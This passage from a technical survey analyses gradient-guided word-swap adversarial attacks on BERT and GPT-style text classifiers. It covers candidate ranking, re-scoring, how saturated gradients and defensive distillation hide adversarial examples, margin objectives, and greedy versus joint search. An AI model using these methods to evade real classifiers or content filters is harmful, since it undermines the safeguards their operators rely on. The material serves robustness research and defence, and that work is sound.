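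Xu and colleagues counted only words made entirely of letters, about 20,000 of them. On average, roughly 1,800 of these words could change the label of a news item when swapped in, and roughly 3,200 could change the label of a film-review sentence. The word "Linux" could change the label of 49% of the news items.

They then tried to find the same swaps with far fewer forward passes:

1. Replace each word in turn with BERT's mask token, which stands for a missing word, and compute the gradient there.
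2. Use that gradient to score every vocabulary word at every position, as a swap from the mask token to the word.
3. Run the classifier on the swaps in order of score, and stop after 512 failures in a row.
4. Try the words that have changed the label of the most other sentences in the same class, each at its best-scoring position, again until 512 failures in a row.

On film reviews, the search took 12,242 queries per sentence, about 2% of the number needed to test a typical sentence exhaustively. It estimated that 91.5% of pairs were safe for news and 86.4% for film reviews, slightly above the exact figures because it missed some working swaps. If both sets of figures come from the same sentences, it found about 93% of the working pairs for news and 84% for film reviews. These results don't come from the first-order score alone, because the last step picks words by how well they worked on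 other sentences.

With the same running time, taking the gradient at the mask token came closer to the exhaustive result than taking it at the original word. This may be because the gradient at the original word describes small changes around that word, while a swap removes it entirely. The mask version needs a forward and a backward pass for every position, while the ordinary version needs one of each for the whole text. For a short text, the mask version still takes far less computation than checking thousands of swaps.

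The study shows that first-order scores can usefully order a long search, but it is much weaker evidence that the top-ranked swap is right. When a sentence has thousands of working swaps and the attack gets thousands of tries, it will find many of them even with a mediocre ranking. A strict synonym attack may have only one working swap among 200, and plain HotFlip tries only one swap at $k = 1$.

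Xu and colleagues also built an attack from these results. It takes the 50 words that changed the most labels, tries them at different positions, and requires a sentence similarity above 0.8. With one swap per text, it succeeded on 82.7% of news items and 93.5% of film reviews. In a sample of successful attacks, annotators judged that 87% of the altered news items and 93% of the altered reviews kept their original label. Ebrahimi and colleagues succeeded on only 2% of texts with one or two swaps. The classifiers differ, but much of the gap is probably because the newer attack does not require the new word to resemble the old one.

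### Guided swaps against random ones

Random replacements also raise the loss, so a high loss after an attack does not prove that the gradient helped. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore paired each gradient-guided swap with a random swap at the same position. They used 300 passages from Wikipedia and six small language models (four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5).

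Their attack picks a set share of positions at random. At each one, it shortlists the 50 tokens with the highest first-order scores, runs the model on all 50, and makes the best swap if it raises the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. Guided swaps raised the loss more than random ones on all six models, with both 5% and 30% of positions selected. On the smallest GPT-2, the loss was 3.92 on clean text. With 5% of positions selected, it rose to 5.38 with guided swaps and 4.81 with random ones, so random swaps raised it about 60% as much as guided ones.

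Chan and colleagues also varied the length of the shortlist on the smallest GPT-2, with 30% of positions selected:

| Replacement at each position | Loss |
|---|---|
| One random token | 8.52 |
| Highest first-order score only | 8.91 |
| Best of the top 50 after re-scoring | 11.03 |
| Best of the top 100 after re-scoring | 11.65 |

The top-scored token alone did only slightly better than a random one, and most of the gradient's advantage appeared when the attack could test more candidates. The comparison with a random token may slightly understate the gradient's advantage, because the one-candidate attack leaves a token in place when the swap would not raise the loss, so it may have changed fewer positions than the random control.

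The guided attack tested 50 tokens at each position, while the random control drew one and kept it. Picking the best of 50 random tokens would also raise the loss, perhaps by a lot. The experiment didn't include this control, so its results don't separate the gradient's contribution to the advantage at 50 candidates from that of the extra forward passes.

### Shortlists and re-scoring

The usual fix for ranking errors is to re-score a shortlist of candidates, as AutoPrompt does. With swaps A and B, a shortlist of two would have let the attack find B. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) re-scores 50 candidates per position, as Wallace and colleagues do. For a 20-token text, this takes 1,000 forward passes per step, compared with about 600,000 to score the whole vocabulary exactly.

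Re-scoring makes the attack much less sensitive to errors in the gradient, because the gradient only has to put a good swap somewhere on the list. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) even replaces the true gradient with a learned prediction, since the attack still uses the true loss to choose the final swap.

If the only swap that works ranks 60th, re-scoring the top 50 will never find it. Running the attack again from the same text produces the same list, so it fails again. Su and colleagues describe a version of this problem in the HotFlip attack on retrievers. The attack picks a position at random and tests the top-scored tokens for that position. If none helps at any position, the attack keeps testing the same candidates.

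Their alternative also uses 150 forward passes per step, but it tests the top five tokens at each of 30 positions, while the older attack tests the top 150 at one position. If none improves the objective, the next step tests ranks six to ten. Against one retriever, this raised the attack success rate by about 15 percentage points on one dataset and 17 on another. These attacks could rewrite a whole 30-token passage over 2,000 steps, so the gains may not carry over to a budget of one or two swaps. However, testing lower-ranked tokens takes only computation and doesn't use up the edit budget.

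An attacker who applies constraints only after shortlisting tokens can also end up with no candidates. *CamoDocs* takes the top-scored tokens, drops the less fluent ones and then computes the exact loss on the rest. This works when many tokens are acceptable, but under strict synonym rules, the top 50 of 30,000 tokens may include no permitted replacements.

Applying the constraints first is safer and often makes a shortlist unnecessary. With ten synonyms for each of 20 words, there are only 200 possible single swaps, and a tester can compute exact scores for all of them. At $k = 1$, those swaps are the entire search space, so a ranking error can no longer explain a failure.

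### Staying close to the original word

The other repair is to consider only replacements with nearby embeddings, where the linear estimate should be more accurate. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to find glitch tokens, which make language models behave strangely and are often hard for them to repeat correctly. The method scores the 32 nearest neighbours of a token, runs the model on the best eight, moves to the best of those and repeats.

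Larger neighbourhoods generally led to fewer detections, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a less accurate linear estimate. This is plausible, but they did not compare estimated and exact scores directly. Earlier work had also found that glitch tokens tend to cluster in embedding space, and a local search would benefit from this clustering even if its estimates were no more accurate.

Short steps usually have small effects, which is a drawback for an attack with a small edit budget. If the margin's gradient has length 2, a replacement at distance 0.3 can lower the margin by at most 0.6 under the linear estimate, which is too little to overcome a margin of 1.0 in one swap. The attack may rank its candidates more accurately and still have none strong enough to change the label. Its failure also doesn't show whether permitted replacements outside the neighbourhood would work.

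Synonym rules do not guarantee short steps either, because they usually measure similarity in a separate embedding space, such as the counter-fitted one. Two words that are close there can be far apart in the classifier's embedding space.

An attacker can avoid part of this trade-off by trying several words in sequence at the same position, as *GlitchMiner* does, and computing a new gradient at each. Only the final word has to satisfy the constraints, and the whole sequence counts as one swap against the budget.

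## When gradients are flat

When gradients saturate, every swap has a first-order score close to zero. This can happen for two reasons. A very confident classifier has a nearly flat loss because its probability for the true label is already close to one. A network can also be flat in its inner layers, so that a small change to a word's embedding barely changes any logit. High confidence usually preserves the ranking of the swaps, but flat inner layers can prevent the gradient from identifying the best swap at all.

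### Confidence shrinks every score equally

With two labels, the loss is $L = \log(1 + e^{-m})$ and the probability of the true label is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$. Differentiating the loss with respect to the margin gives $-(1 - p)$, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla_{e_i} L = (1 - p)\, \nabla_{e_i}(-m) .$$

The gradient on the right measures how fast the margin falls as the embedding moves. The factor $1 - p$ is a single number for the whole text, the same at every position and for every candidate. Take two swaps that the linear estimate predicts will lower the margin by 2 and by 1:

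| Margin | $1 - p$ | Loss score of the stronger swap | Loss score of the weaker swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000091 | 0.000045 |

The stronger swap always scores twice as much as the weaker one, so greedy search picks it at any confidence. After the swap, the attack computes a new $p$, which again affects all the remaining candidates equally. In exact arithmetic, confidence alone therefore cannot make greedy HotFlip fail on a two-label classifier. The attack may still fail on a confident text, but only if the margin is too large for the budget or the ranking is wrong for another reason.

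### Attacks that use the size of the gradient

The scores keep their order but become far too small. At a margin of 4, a swap that lowers the margin by 5 has a loss score of 0.09 but actually raises the loss by 1.30. An attack that stops when no score exceeds 0.1 would therefore stop on a text whose predicted class one swap could change.

Fixed step sizes cause a similar failure. Some attacks move the embedding by a fixed multiple of the loss gradient and then choose the nearest token. If the margin is 10, the margin's gradient has length 2 and the multiplier is 1, the embedding moves by only 0.00009, so the nearest token is still the original one.

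The factor $1 - p$ also affects beam search that sums scores along a path, as in HotFlip. Each text on the path has its own value of this factor, so a swap made at a high margin adds much less to the total than an equally useful swap made later.

Flat gradients make penalties with a fixed weight harder to tune. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) studied image attacks that minimise the size of the change plus a constant times a loss. The cross-entropy gradient averaged about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial one, so a constant large enough to start the attack soon became far too large. With the constant tuned for each image, cross-entropy still succeeded every time on handwritten digits, but in a typical comparison its changes were 25% larger than those of an attack on the margin. A word-swap attack that subtracts a fixed penalty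 for awkward wording would face the same problem, since the penalty could outweigh every swap's score when the classifier is confident.

### When the probability rounds to one

Computers store numbers with limited precision. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives this precision as $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit numbers and $2^{-10}$ for 16-bit ones. Adding less than half that amount to 1 leaves exactly 1. Since $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$, the computed $p$ becomes exactly 1 when the margin $m$ reaches about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 8 in 16-bit.

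If the software computes $1 - p$ as a single number, every score is then zero. But most classifiers have a separate logit for each label, and the software computes a derivative for each. The true label's derivative, $p - 1$, rounds to zero, but the other label's derivative equals that label's probability, which is tiny but still large enough to store. At a margin of 18, a swap that lowers the true label's logit by 2 scores zero, while one that raises the other logit by 1 scores about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, so the attack picks the weaker swap. In practice, the ranking of swaps may often stay the same, because training a two-label classifier pushes its two logits in opposite directions.

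At much larger margins, the other label's probability rounds to zero as well. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found this in an image classifier trained with defensive distillation, which made its logits far larger. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 without distillation, and in most cases the wrong labels' probabilities were exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

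Exact scores have the same weakness if the attacker computes them from the loss. A swap that lowers the margin from 25 to 20 makes progress, but in 32-bit arithmetic the computed loss is typically zero both before and after, so re-scoring a shortlist by loss would miss that progress.

Ordinary image classifiers can reach such margins. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found that many of the images on which attacks failed had a loss below $10^{-8}$, which with two labels would mean a margin above 18. They then reran the attacks, aiming for the second most likely label instead of away from the true one. On one network, this lowered accuracy from 19.78% to 3.36% under a one-step attack and from 2.02% to 0.40% under a many-step attack. The one-step attack uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate,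 so a small gradient doesn't weaken it unless rounding corrupts the gradient. However, aiming for a particular label also changes the gradient's direction, so rounding may not explain the whole improvement.

Text classifiers are probably less affected in 32-bit arithmetic. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports an average confidence of 97.08% on film reviews for a normally trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. With two labels, that corresponds to a margin of about 3.5. Individual texts can have much larger margins, and the 16-bit limit of 8 is easier to reach.

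### More than two labels

With more labels, confidence can affect the direction of the gradient as well as its length. The cross-entropy gradient given by Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, rearranges to

$$\nabla_{e_i} L = (1 - p_y) \sum_{c \neq y} q_c\, \nabla_{e_i}(z_c - z_y), \qquad q_c = \frac{p_c}{1 - p_y} .$$

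The weights $q_c$ sum to one and depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong labels. The loss gradient therefore follows a weighted average over all the wrong labels, although the attacker needs only one of them to overtake the true label.

Suppose the true label's logit is 3.5 and the wrong labels' logits are 2.0 and 1.8, so their weights are 0.55 and 0.45. The first possible swap raises both wrong logits by 1, and the second raises only the higher one, by 1.6. Leaving out the common factor, the first scores 1.0 and the second 0.88, so the attack makes the first swap. This swap lowers the margin from 1.5 to 0.5, while the second would have lowered it to −0.1 and changed the label.

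Multiplying all the logits by ten makes the classifier more confident but raises the runner-up's weight to 0.88, and the attack then chooses the right swap. Dividing them by ten makes the two weights nearly equal, and the attack still chooses the wrong swap. An attacker who scales down the logits to avoid rounding can therefore change the order of the swaps, which could not happen with two labels.

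### Attacking the margin directly

Most of these problems disappear if the attacker differentiates the margin instead of the loss. The score becomes

$$s_i^{m}(a \to b) = -(E_b - E_a)^\top \nabla_{e_i} m ,$$

which is the predicted fall in the margin. It contains no probabilities, so it doesn't shrink as confidence rises or mix in labels that are far behind. It still takes one forward and one backward pass, and the attacker can compare the prediction directly with the margin that remains.

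Lee and Chandrakasan's fix works for nearly the same reason. When $p_y$ is close to one, the gradient of the loss for the runner-up label nearly equals the gradient of the margin. Yu and colleagues keep the cross-entropy loss but rescale the logits before computing it. They divide the logits by the current gap between the top two, which they treat as a constant, and multiply them by a chosen number. This keeps the computation out of the range where rounding causes significant errors.

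Croce and Hein compared the cross-entropy and margin objectives on 43 image classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes. Under the same many-step attack, average accuracy was 54.84% with the cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin. The comparison does not separate the effect of rounding from the effect of having several labels.

When there are more than two labels, the margin tracks only the current runner-up, but a label in third place may be easier to reach with the permitted swaps. Croce and Hein address this by attacking up to nine alternative labels, which requires a separate run for each. The size of the margin also depends on the scale of the logits, so a threshold or penalty weight may need adjusting from one model to the next.

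### Flat regions inside the network

Changing the objective does not help if the logits themselves are flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x) .$$

ReLU, a common activation function, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. At $x = 2$, the input to ReLU is −1, so $f$ is 1 and its gradient is zero. Moving $x$ to 0 lowers $f$ to 0, but $f$ only starts to fall once $x$ drops below 1.

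Suppose a classifier's margin is $f(x) - 0.5$ and a permitted swap moves $x$ from 2 to 0. The margin falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and the label changes, yet the swap's first-order score is zero. Any swap elsewhere in the text with a predicted effect of even 0.01 ranks above it. Higher precision would not help. A correction for curvature would not help either, because the second derivative at $x = 2$ is also zero.

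In a flat region, a single forward pass on the swapped text still shows the swap's effect, unlike in text with redundant words, where even the exact score of each single swap is close to zero.

### Where a text classifier can be flat

In a transformer such as BERT, each attention head computes a weighted average over the tokens. It applies softmax to attention scores to get the weights, just as the classifier applies softmax to logits to get probabilities. The derivative of a weight $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1 - a)$, which is 0.25 when $a$ is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when $a$ is 0.001 or 0.999.

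Flat gradients are clearest for words that an attention head ignores. Suppose a filler word has an attention weight of 0.001, and replacing it would raise its attention score by 9.1. The linear estimate of the new weight is about 0.01, but the actual weight is 0.9. The gradient through the word's content is small too, because the head multiplies that content by the old weight. If a word already receives nearly all the attention, the gradient still reflects changes to the word's content, but not the possibility of moving attention elsewhere. One saturated head need not make the whole gradient zero, because other heads and connections that bypass the attention step can also carry a gradient.

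Activation functions can also flatten the response. BERT's standard classifier passes the marker token's final vector through a tanh function, whose slope is 1 at an input of 0 but about 0.01 at an input of 3. BERT's inner layers use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that is almost flat for strongly negative inputs.

Convolutional text classifiers often use max pooling, which keeps only each filter's largest response across the text. If a filter responds with 0.9 at one word and 0.2 at another, the second word gets no gradient from that filter. Replacing the second word with one that produces a response of 1.5 would still raise the filter's output by 0.6.

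Lee and Chandrakasan measured this kind of switching in a small image network. When a one-step attack changed each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units switched. Computing the gradient with smooth substitutes for these units usually changed the attack results by only about one percentage point, but it changed them by more than ten points for the one-step attack on one network. A word swap may well switch more units than these small pixel changes.

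### How much has been measured on text

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, measured how close several language models are to full saturation. They multiplied all of a model's weights by 1,000, which makes its soft choices almost hard, and compared its internal vectors before and after on 100 sentences. In the final layer, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet and 0.65 for RoBERTa. BERT, the usual target of word-swap attacks, scored lower than these models. The measurements cover pretrained models, not classifiers trained for a task, and similar vectors do not prove that the gradients are small.

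Wang (2025), in *Attention Saturation and Gradient Suppression at Inflection Layers*, studied a model closer to those that attackers target. Wang trained BERT on sentiment data for either one or eight epochs, then recorded gradients while training it further on film reviews. The loss gradients at the layers' outputs were about 20 times smaller after eight epochs than after one. But longer training also makes a classifier more confident, and a rise in average confidence from 96% to 99.8% would by itself shrink the factor $1 - p$ in the loss gradient twentyfold. Recording the margin's gradient instead would have removed this factor.

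Wang also measured the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when a head concentrates on few tokens. Entropy was lowest in the sixth of BERT's twelve layers, at 1.055 to 1.196, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about three tokens. That is far from complete saturation, although individual heads may be much more concentrated than the average. Wang treats low entropy as a sign of saturation but acknowledges that it doesn't establish a cause.

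*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) compares two matched language models with 7 billion parameters, one with softmax attention and one that uses a sigmoid function instead. Attention was much sparser in the softmax model. This supports the idea that softmax attention tends to become concentrated, but the comparison did not involve attacks.

Evidence for the saturation explanation is uneven on text. Raina and colleagues showed that extreme confidence can hide adversarial examples from attacks on text classifiers, but the direct evidence on rounding and on the benefit of using the margin comes from images. Flat regions inside the network have a clear theoretical mechanism, and there is some evidence that transformers are partly saturated. None of these measurements shows how often an attack misses a working word swap because of saturation. Flat regions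 may account for part of the ranking error that Su and colleagues found in retrievers, but their study did not test the cause.

A gradient of normal size doesn't rule out gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list vanishing gradients as one of several ways a defence can disrupt an attack. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, expected image models with masked gradients to have larger gradients than other models, because their loss rises sharply near the input and then falls again.

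### Averaging gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with flat regions by averaging the gradient along a straight line between two inputs. They call the method integrated gradients and use it to measure how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction. Applied to a swap with step $\delta = E_b - E_a$, the same idea gives

$$m(e_i + \delta) - m(e_i) = \delta^\top \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} m(e_i + \alpha \delta)\, d\alpha .$$

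In the one-variable example, the slope is 0 for the first half of the path from 2 to 0 and 1 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the step of −2 gives the correct change of −1.

But the left-hand side is the exact change in the margin, which takes one forward pass on the swapped text to compute. Averaging many gradients along each swap's path would compute the same number more slowly.

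The method can save computation only if many candidates share a path. For example, an attacker can average the gradient along the path between the zero vector and the original embedding, and use that average to score every candidate. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector as the starting point for text. In the one-variable example, a replacement at $x = 0.5$ would get a predicted change of −0.75, while the true change is −0.5. A replacement at $x = 1.2$ would get −0.4, while the true change is 0. The averaged gradient ranks the two correctly, but its scores are again estimates, so the attacker still has to run the model on the highest-ranked candidates.

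Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 gradient computations per input for most networks and 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, computing gradients at 50 points on the path takes about as much as 150 forward passes. Moving one word at a time in a 20-word text would take 20 times as much computation. Moving all the words together avoids this increase, but the gradients are then computed for a text in which every word is fading out, rather than one in which a single word changes.

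Path averaging helps little under strict synonym rules, where the attacker can score every swap exactly. It is more useful when any word in the vocabulary is a candidate. A simpler alternative is to take the gradient at the mask token, as Xu and colleagues did, which tests only one point other than the original word.

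## Choosing swaps one at a time or together

Running the model on every candidate removes ranking errors, including those from flat gradients. An attack with exact scores can still fail, because greedy search evaluates each swap on its own and some swaps change the label only in combination.

### When either of two words is enough

Take the review "The film is charming and witty" and a classifier that predicts "positive" as long as it finds one strong word of praise. Suppose there are three permitted swaps, with these effects:

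| Swaps made | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| "charming" → "cute" | 2.9 |
| "witty" → "wry" | 2.9 |
| "film" → "movie" | 2.8 |
| "film" and either adjective | 2.7 |
| Both adjectives | −1.0 |
| All three | −1.2 |

With a budget of two and exact scores for every swap, greedy search first replaces "movie", because that swap lowers the margin most. It then replaces one adjective and stops at a margin of 2.7, although replacing both adjectives would have changed the label.

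With a budget of three, greedy search succeeds on its last swap, but only because the text contains a single distraction. If another filler word had a swap that lowered the margin by 0.15, greedy search would make that swap second and finish at 2.55. One wasted swap uses up a third of a budget of three, but only about 4% of the 23 swaps that a 10% budget allows in an average IMDB review.

Real classifiers show this kind of redundancy. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) measured how pairs of words interact in DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on film-review sentiment. When a single negative adjective described a noun, it stood out as the word that made the phrase negative, but each adjective mattered less as more were added. The paper illustrates this effect with examples and does not measure how often it protects a text from attack.

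### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

Greedy search has a performance guarantee when swaps have diminishing returns. Let $f(S)$ be the largest fall in the margin that an attacker can achieve by changing only words at the positions in $S$. The function $f$ is submodular if adding a position to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

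$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T) \quad \text{for } S \subseteq T,\ i \notin T .$$

If this holds, choosing $k$ positions greedily achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the fall that the best $k$ positions would produce. Suppose greedy search has chosen a set $S$ and is still short of the best possible fall. Adding all $k$ of the best positions to $S$ would close that gap. With diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least the whole gap, so the best of them closes at least $1/k$ of it, and greedy search's next choice does at least as well. After $k$ steps, at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the original gap remains, which is less than $1/e$.

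The guarantee applies to the fall in the margin, not directly to whether the label changes. Suppose the best three swaps lower the margin by 5 and the attacker needs a fall of 4. The general bound guarantees greedy search a fall of only 3.16. The exact bound for three swaps is $1 - (2/3)^3$, or about 70% of the best possible fall, which guarantees 3.52. Greedy search may do better, but it can also fall short of 4 without breaking the guarantee. To be sure of a fall of 4 in three swaps, the attacker would need a text whose best three swaps lower the margin by about 5.7.

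Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified classifiers, measuring the output for the attacker's target label instead of the fall in the margin. The first is a convolutional network with no dropout or softmax layer, no overlap between its windows of words, and no negative final weights. The attacker may use only replacements that do not lower any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights on that unit, and a non-decreasing activation function that flattens as its input grows. Neither proof covers the classifiers in their experiments, because the recurrent one had 512 hidden units and the convolutional one kept dropout on.

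Computing their $f$ also takes more work than ordinary greedy search. Whenever the attacker adds a position, $f$ takes the best combination of words across all the chosen positions. With ten replacements per word, three positions have $11^3 = 1{,}331$ combinations, counting the original words. A search that keeps its earlier replacements checks only a few of these combinations, so the guarantee does not directly cover it.

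### Why redundant words break the assumption

In the example, replacing "witty" lowers the margin by 0.1 in the original text but by 3.9 after "charming" has been replaced. The same swap gains more when added to a larger set of swaps, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

Suppose a filter in the convolutional network detects praise and responds with 0.9 to both "charming" and "witty". With max pooling, replacing one word leaves the output at 0.9, and the output falls only when the attacker replaces both. The proof's conditions exclude this case because they don't allow replacements that lower a filter's response. The proof covers attacks that add evidence for the wrong label, where max pooling produces diminishing returns because a second strong word adds little to the first.

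Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) measured a violation of submodularity in BERT trained on IMDB in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*. One swap raised the probability of the negative label by 0.0000029 in the original text and by 0.0000048 after another word had changed. These increases correspond to drops in the margin of about 0.11 and 0.16. This disproves submodularity for that classifier, but the two swaps together lowered a margin of about 10.6 by only 0.26. The example doesn't show whether violations are often large enough to make greedy search fail.

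### Looking past the best next swap

Liu and colleagues propose a local search that can undo earlier choices. At each step, it adds a swap, removes one, or exchanges one for another, whichever helps most. In the example with a budget of two, greedy search ended with swaps at "film" and one adjective. Local search could then restore "film" and replace the other adjective, which would take the margin to −1.0. It would still get stuck if two filler swaps had used up the budget, because exchanging one of them for an adjective would make the margin worse.

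In Liu and colleagues' experiments, plain greedy search consistently had lower success rates than local search. They also proved a bound for local search that holds without submodularity but weakens the further the function is from diminishing returns. If the function is submodular and some word has more than two candidates, local search reaches at least half the best achievable probability of the wrong label. Half of any probability is at most 0.5, so this bound alone cannot guarantee a label change in a two-label classifier. It also applies to attacks that may change every word once, with no overall edit budget.

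Beam search can also find the pair, but only if at least one of its two swaps ranks high enough to stay in the beam after the first step. A beam of width two would keep "movie" and one of the adjective swaps, then find the successful pair at the second step. If ten filler swaps each lowered the margin by more than 0.1, a beam of width eight would drop both adjective swaps.

Lei and colleagues' method tests combinations of swaps at five positions, so it can find such pairs directly. With three candidates per word plus the original, it checks $4^5 = 1{,}024$ texts. On fake-news detection with a convolutional classifier, raising the limit from 5% to 20% of the words increased greedy search's success rate only from 26.2% to 28.4%. Testing combinations had a success rate of 39.7% at the 5% limit, although dropout may account for part of the gap.

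Population methods keep many altered texts and mix them. A genetic algorithm combines swaps from two texts and then changes another word. Particle swarm search moves each text towards its own best version so far and the best text in the population. Both can combine two swaps that looked useless separately, though they may need thousands of forward passes.

### Search methods on the same candidates

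Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared these approaches in *Searching for a Search Method*, holding the search space constant. They attacked BERT and LSTM classifiers on Yelp reviews, movie reviews and SNLI, taking replacements from three sources: the counter-fitted embedding space; WordNet, a database of synonyms and related words; and HowNet, which describes each word by its basic units of meaning. Every attack had to preserve parts of speech and pass a similarity threshold of 0.9, and could change each word only once.

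Greedy search in this comparison tests every permitted swap at every open position. A cheaper version first puts the positions in order, then works through them and makes the best swap at each. Yoo and colleagues ordered positions by the size of the gradient, at random, or by how much the prediction changed when they masked each word with an unknown-word token. They used exact scores to choose the replacements, so the gradient affected only the order of positions. With HowNet replacements against BERT, the results were:

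| Search method | Yelp success | Yelp queries | Yelp words changed | SNLI success | SNLI queries | SNLI words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 93.2% | 3,668 | 2.52% | 87.3% | 77 | 5.02% |
| Beam, width 8 | 95.6% | 19,810 | 2.42% | 89.4% | 125 | 5.02% |
| Particle swarm | 96.6% | 62,346 | 6.08% | 89.1% | 398 | 5.14% |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.3% | 11,015 | 4.21% | 89.0% | 477 | 5.14% |
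| Ordered by masking | 92.3% | 344 | 4.73% | 85.1% | 47 | 5.65% |
| Ordered by gradient | 77.6% | 189 | 5.58% | 68.4% | 25 | 5.90% |
| Random order | 72.3% | 279 | 7.46% | 82.6% | 30 | 6.19% |

The query counts are averages over successful attacks, and the shares of words changed cover only texts that every method managed to attack.

Beam search beat greedy search on Yelp by 2.4 percentage points but used more than five times as many queries. Its largest advantage over all datasets, classifiers and replacement sources was 6.4 points. Particle swarm search did much better than greedy search in one case, Yelp with WordNet replacements, where it succeeded on 74.9% of texts and greedy search succeeded on 63.2%. There, at least 11.7% of the texts had a permitted adversarial version that greedy search missed even though its scores were exact.

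Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular. The small gap between greedy and beam search is consistent with this, but beam search also adds one swap at a time, so it can miss the same pairs of swaps that greedy search misses. No method searched exhaustively, so we can't tell from the comparison how many adversarial texts every method missed.

Gradient order did only slightly better than random order on Yelp and 14 points worse on SNLI. The SNLI result is unusual. With the other two replacement sources, gradient order did better than random order on SNLI by less than one point, and against the LSTM it did better by 1.7 points on Yelp and 8.6 on movie reviews with HowNet replacements. Yoo and colleagues don't explain the reversal. One possible cause is that the ranking ignores the gradient's direction. A poor early swap also uses up some of the permitted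 difference from the original text, which can block a better swap later.

Fixing the order of swaps in advance can lower an attack's success rate, even with a good ranking. On movie reviews with HowNet replacements, greedy search succeeded on 78.6% of texts and masking order on 53.6%. Including the effect of each position's best replacement in the ranking raised success to 73.6%, but required nearly as many queries as greedy search.

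### What the comparison implies for small budgets

None of these attacks had a fixed $k$, so the table doesn't show success rates for two or three swaps. Methods that change a larger share of words would probably lose more of their successes under a limit. In a 200-word review, the Yelp averages correspond to about five changes for greedy or beam search, nine for masking order, 12 for particle swarm search and 15 for random order. A budget of five would probably remove many of particle swarm's successes and could reverse its small lead over beam search.

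SNLI texts are much shorter. In a 20-word text, one change is 5% of the words, so many of the SNLI successes probably needed only one swap. At $k = 1$, full greedy search tests every permitted text, so no other search can do better. An attack that fixes the order of positions in advance tests only the first position where it has a replacement, so it can still miss a swap that works elsewhere.

At $k = 2$, full greedy search can fail by choosing a first swap that is not part of any successful pair. In a short text, a tester can rule this out by checking every pair, but joint optimization becomes more attractive at larger budgets.

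### Optimizing all positions together

Joint methods let every position change gradually, so the gradient can pick up interactions that are invisible in the original text. In the example, let $u$, $v$ and $w$ measure how far "charming", "witty" and "film" have moved towards their replacements, from 0 to 1. One formula that matches the table is

$$m = 3 - 0.1u - 0.1v - 0.2w - 3.8uv .$$

At the original text, the margin falls at a rate of 0.1 for each adjective and 0.2 for "film". A small gradient step might move the three to $u = v = 0.1$ and $w = 0.2$. The rate for each adjective is now $0.1 + 3.8 \times 0.1 = 0.48$, so the next step moves the adjectives further than "film". Greedy search never visits this point because it replaces whole words.

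The intermediate point isn't a text, however, and the attack has to turn its result back into words. Three methods do this in different ways:

| Method | What becomes continuous | How the attack recovers words | Limit on edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA (2021) | Probabilities of all vocabulary tokens at every position | Draws texts from the probabilities | None |
| T-PGD (2023) | The token embeddings | Decodes them with a language-model layer | None |
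| TextGrad (2022) | Which positions to change and which candidates to use | Draws positions and candidates from the probabilities | At most $k$ tokens |

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* introduced GBDA, which gives each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The classifier receives the average of the token embeddings at each position, weighted by these probabilities. Gumbel-softmax uses random noise to push each set of probabilities towards a single token while keeping the calculation differentiable. The attack adjusts the probabilities for 100 steps, then draws up to 100 texts from them and stops when one fools the classifier.

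The paper states that GBDA cut BERT's accuracy on AG-News from 94.2% to 2.5%, although its results table gives the original accuracy as 95.1%. That run did not limit the number of edits. The objective penalized awkward wording and loss of similarity to the original text, but a large enough gain in fooling the classifier could outweigh both penalties. The attack could also use any word in the vocabulary, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work if limited to three synonym swaps.

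**T-PGD**, introduced in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), adds small changes to all the token embeddings at once. It passes the result through part of BERT, then decodes a new text using the layer that normally predicts masked words. If that text doesn't fool the classifier, the attack continues from the altered embeddings rather than the embeddings of the decoded words, so small steps can accumulate until a word changes.

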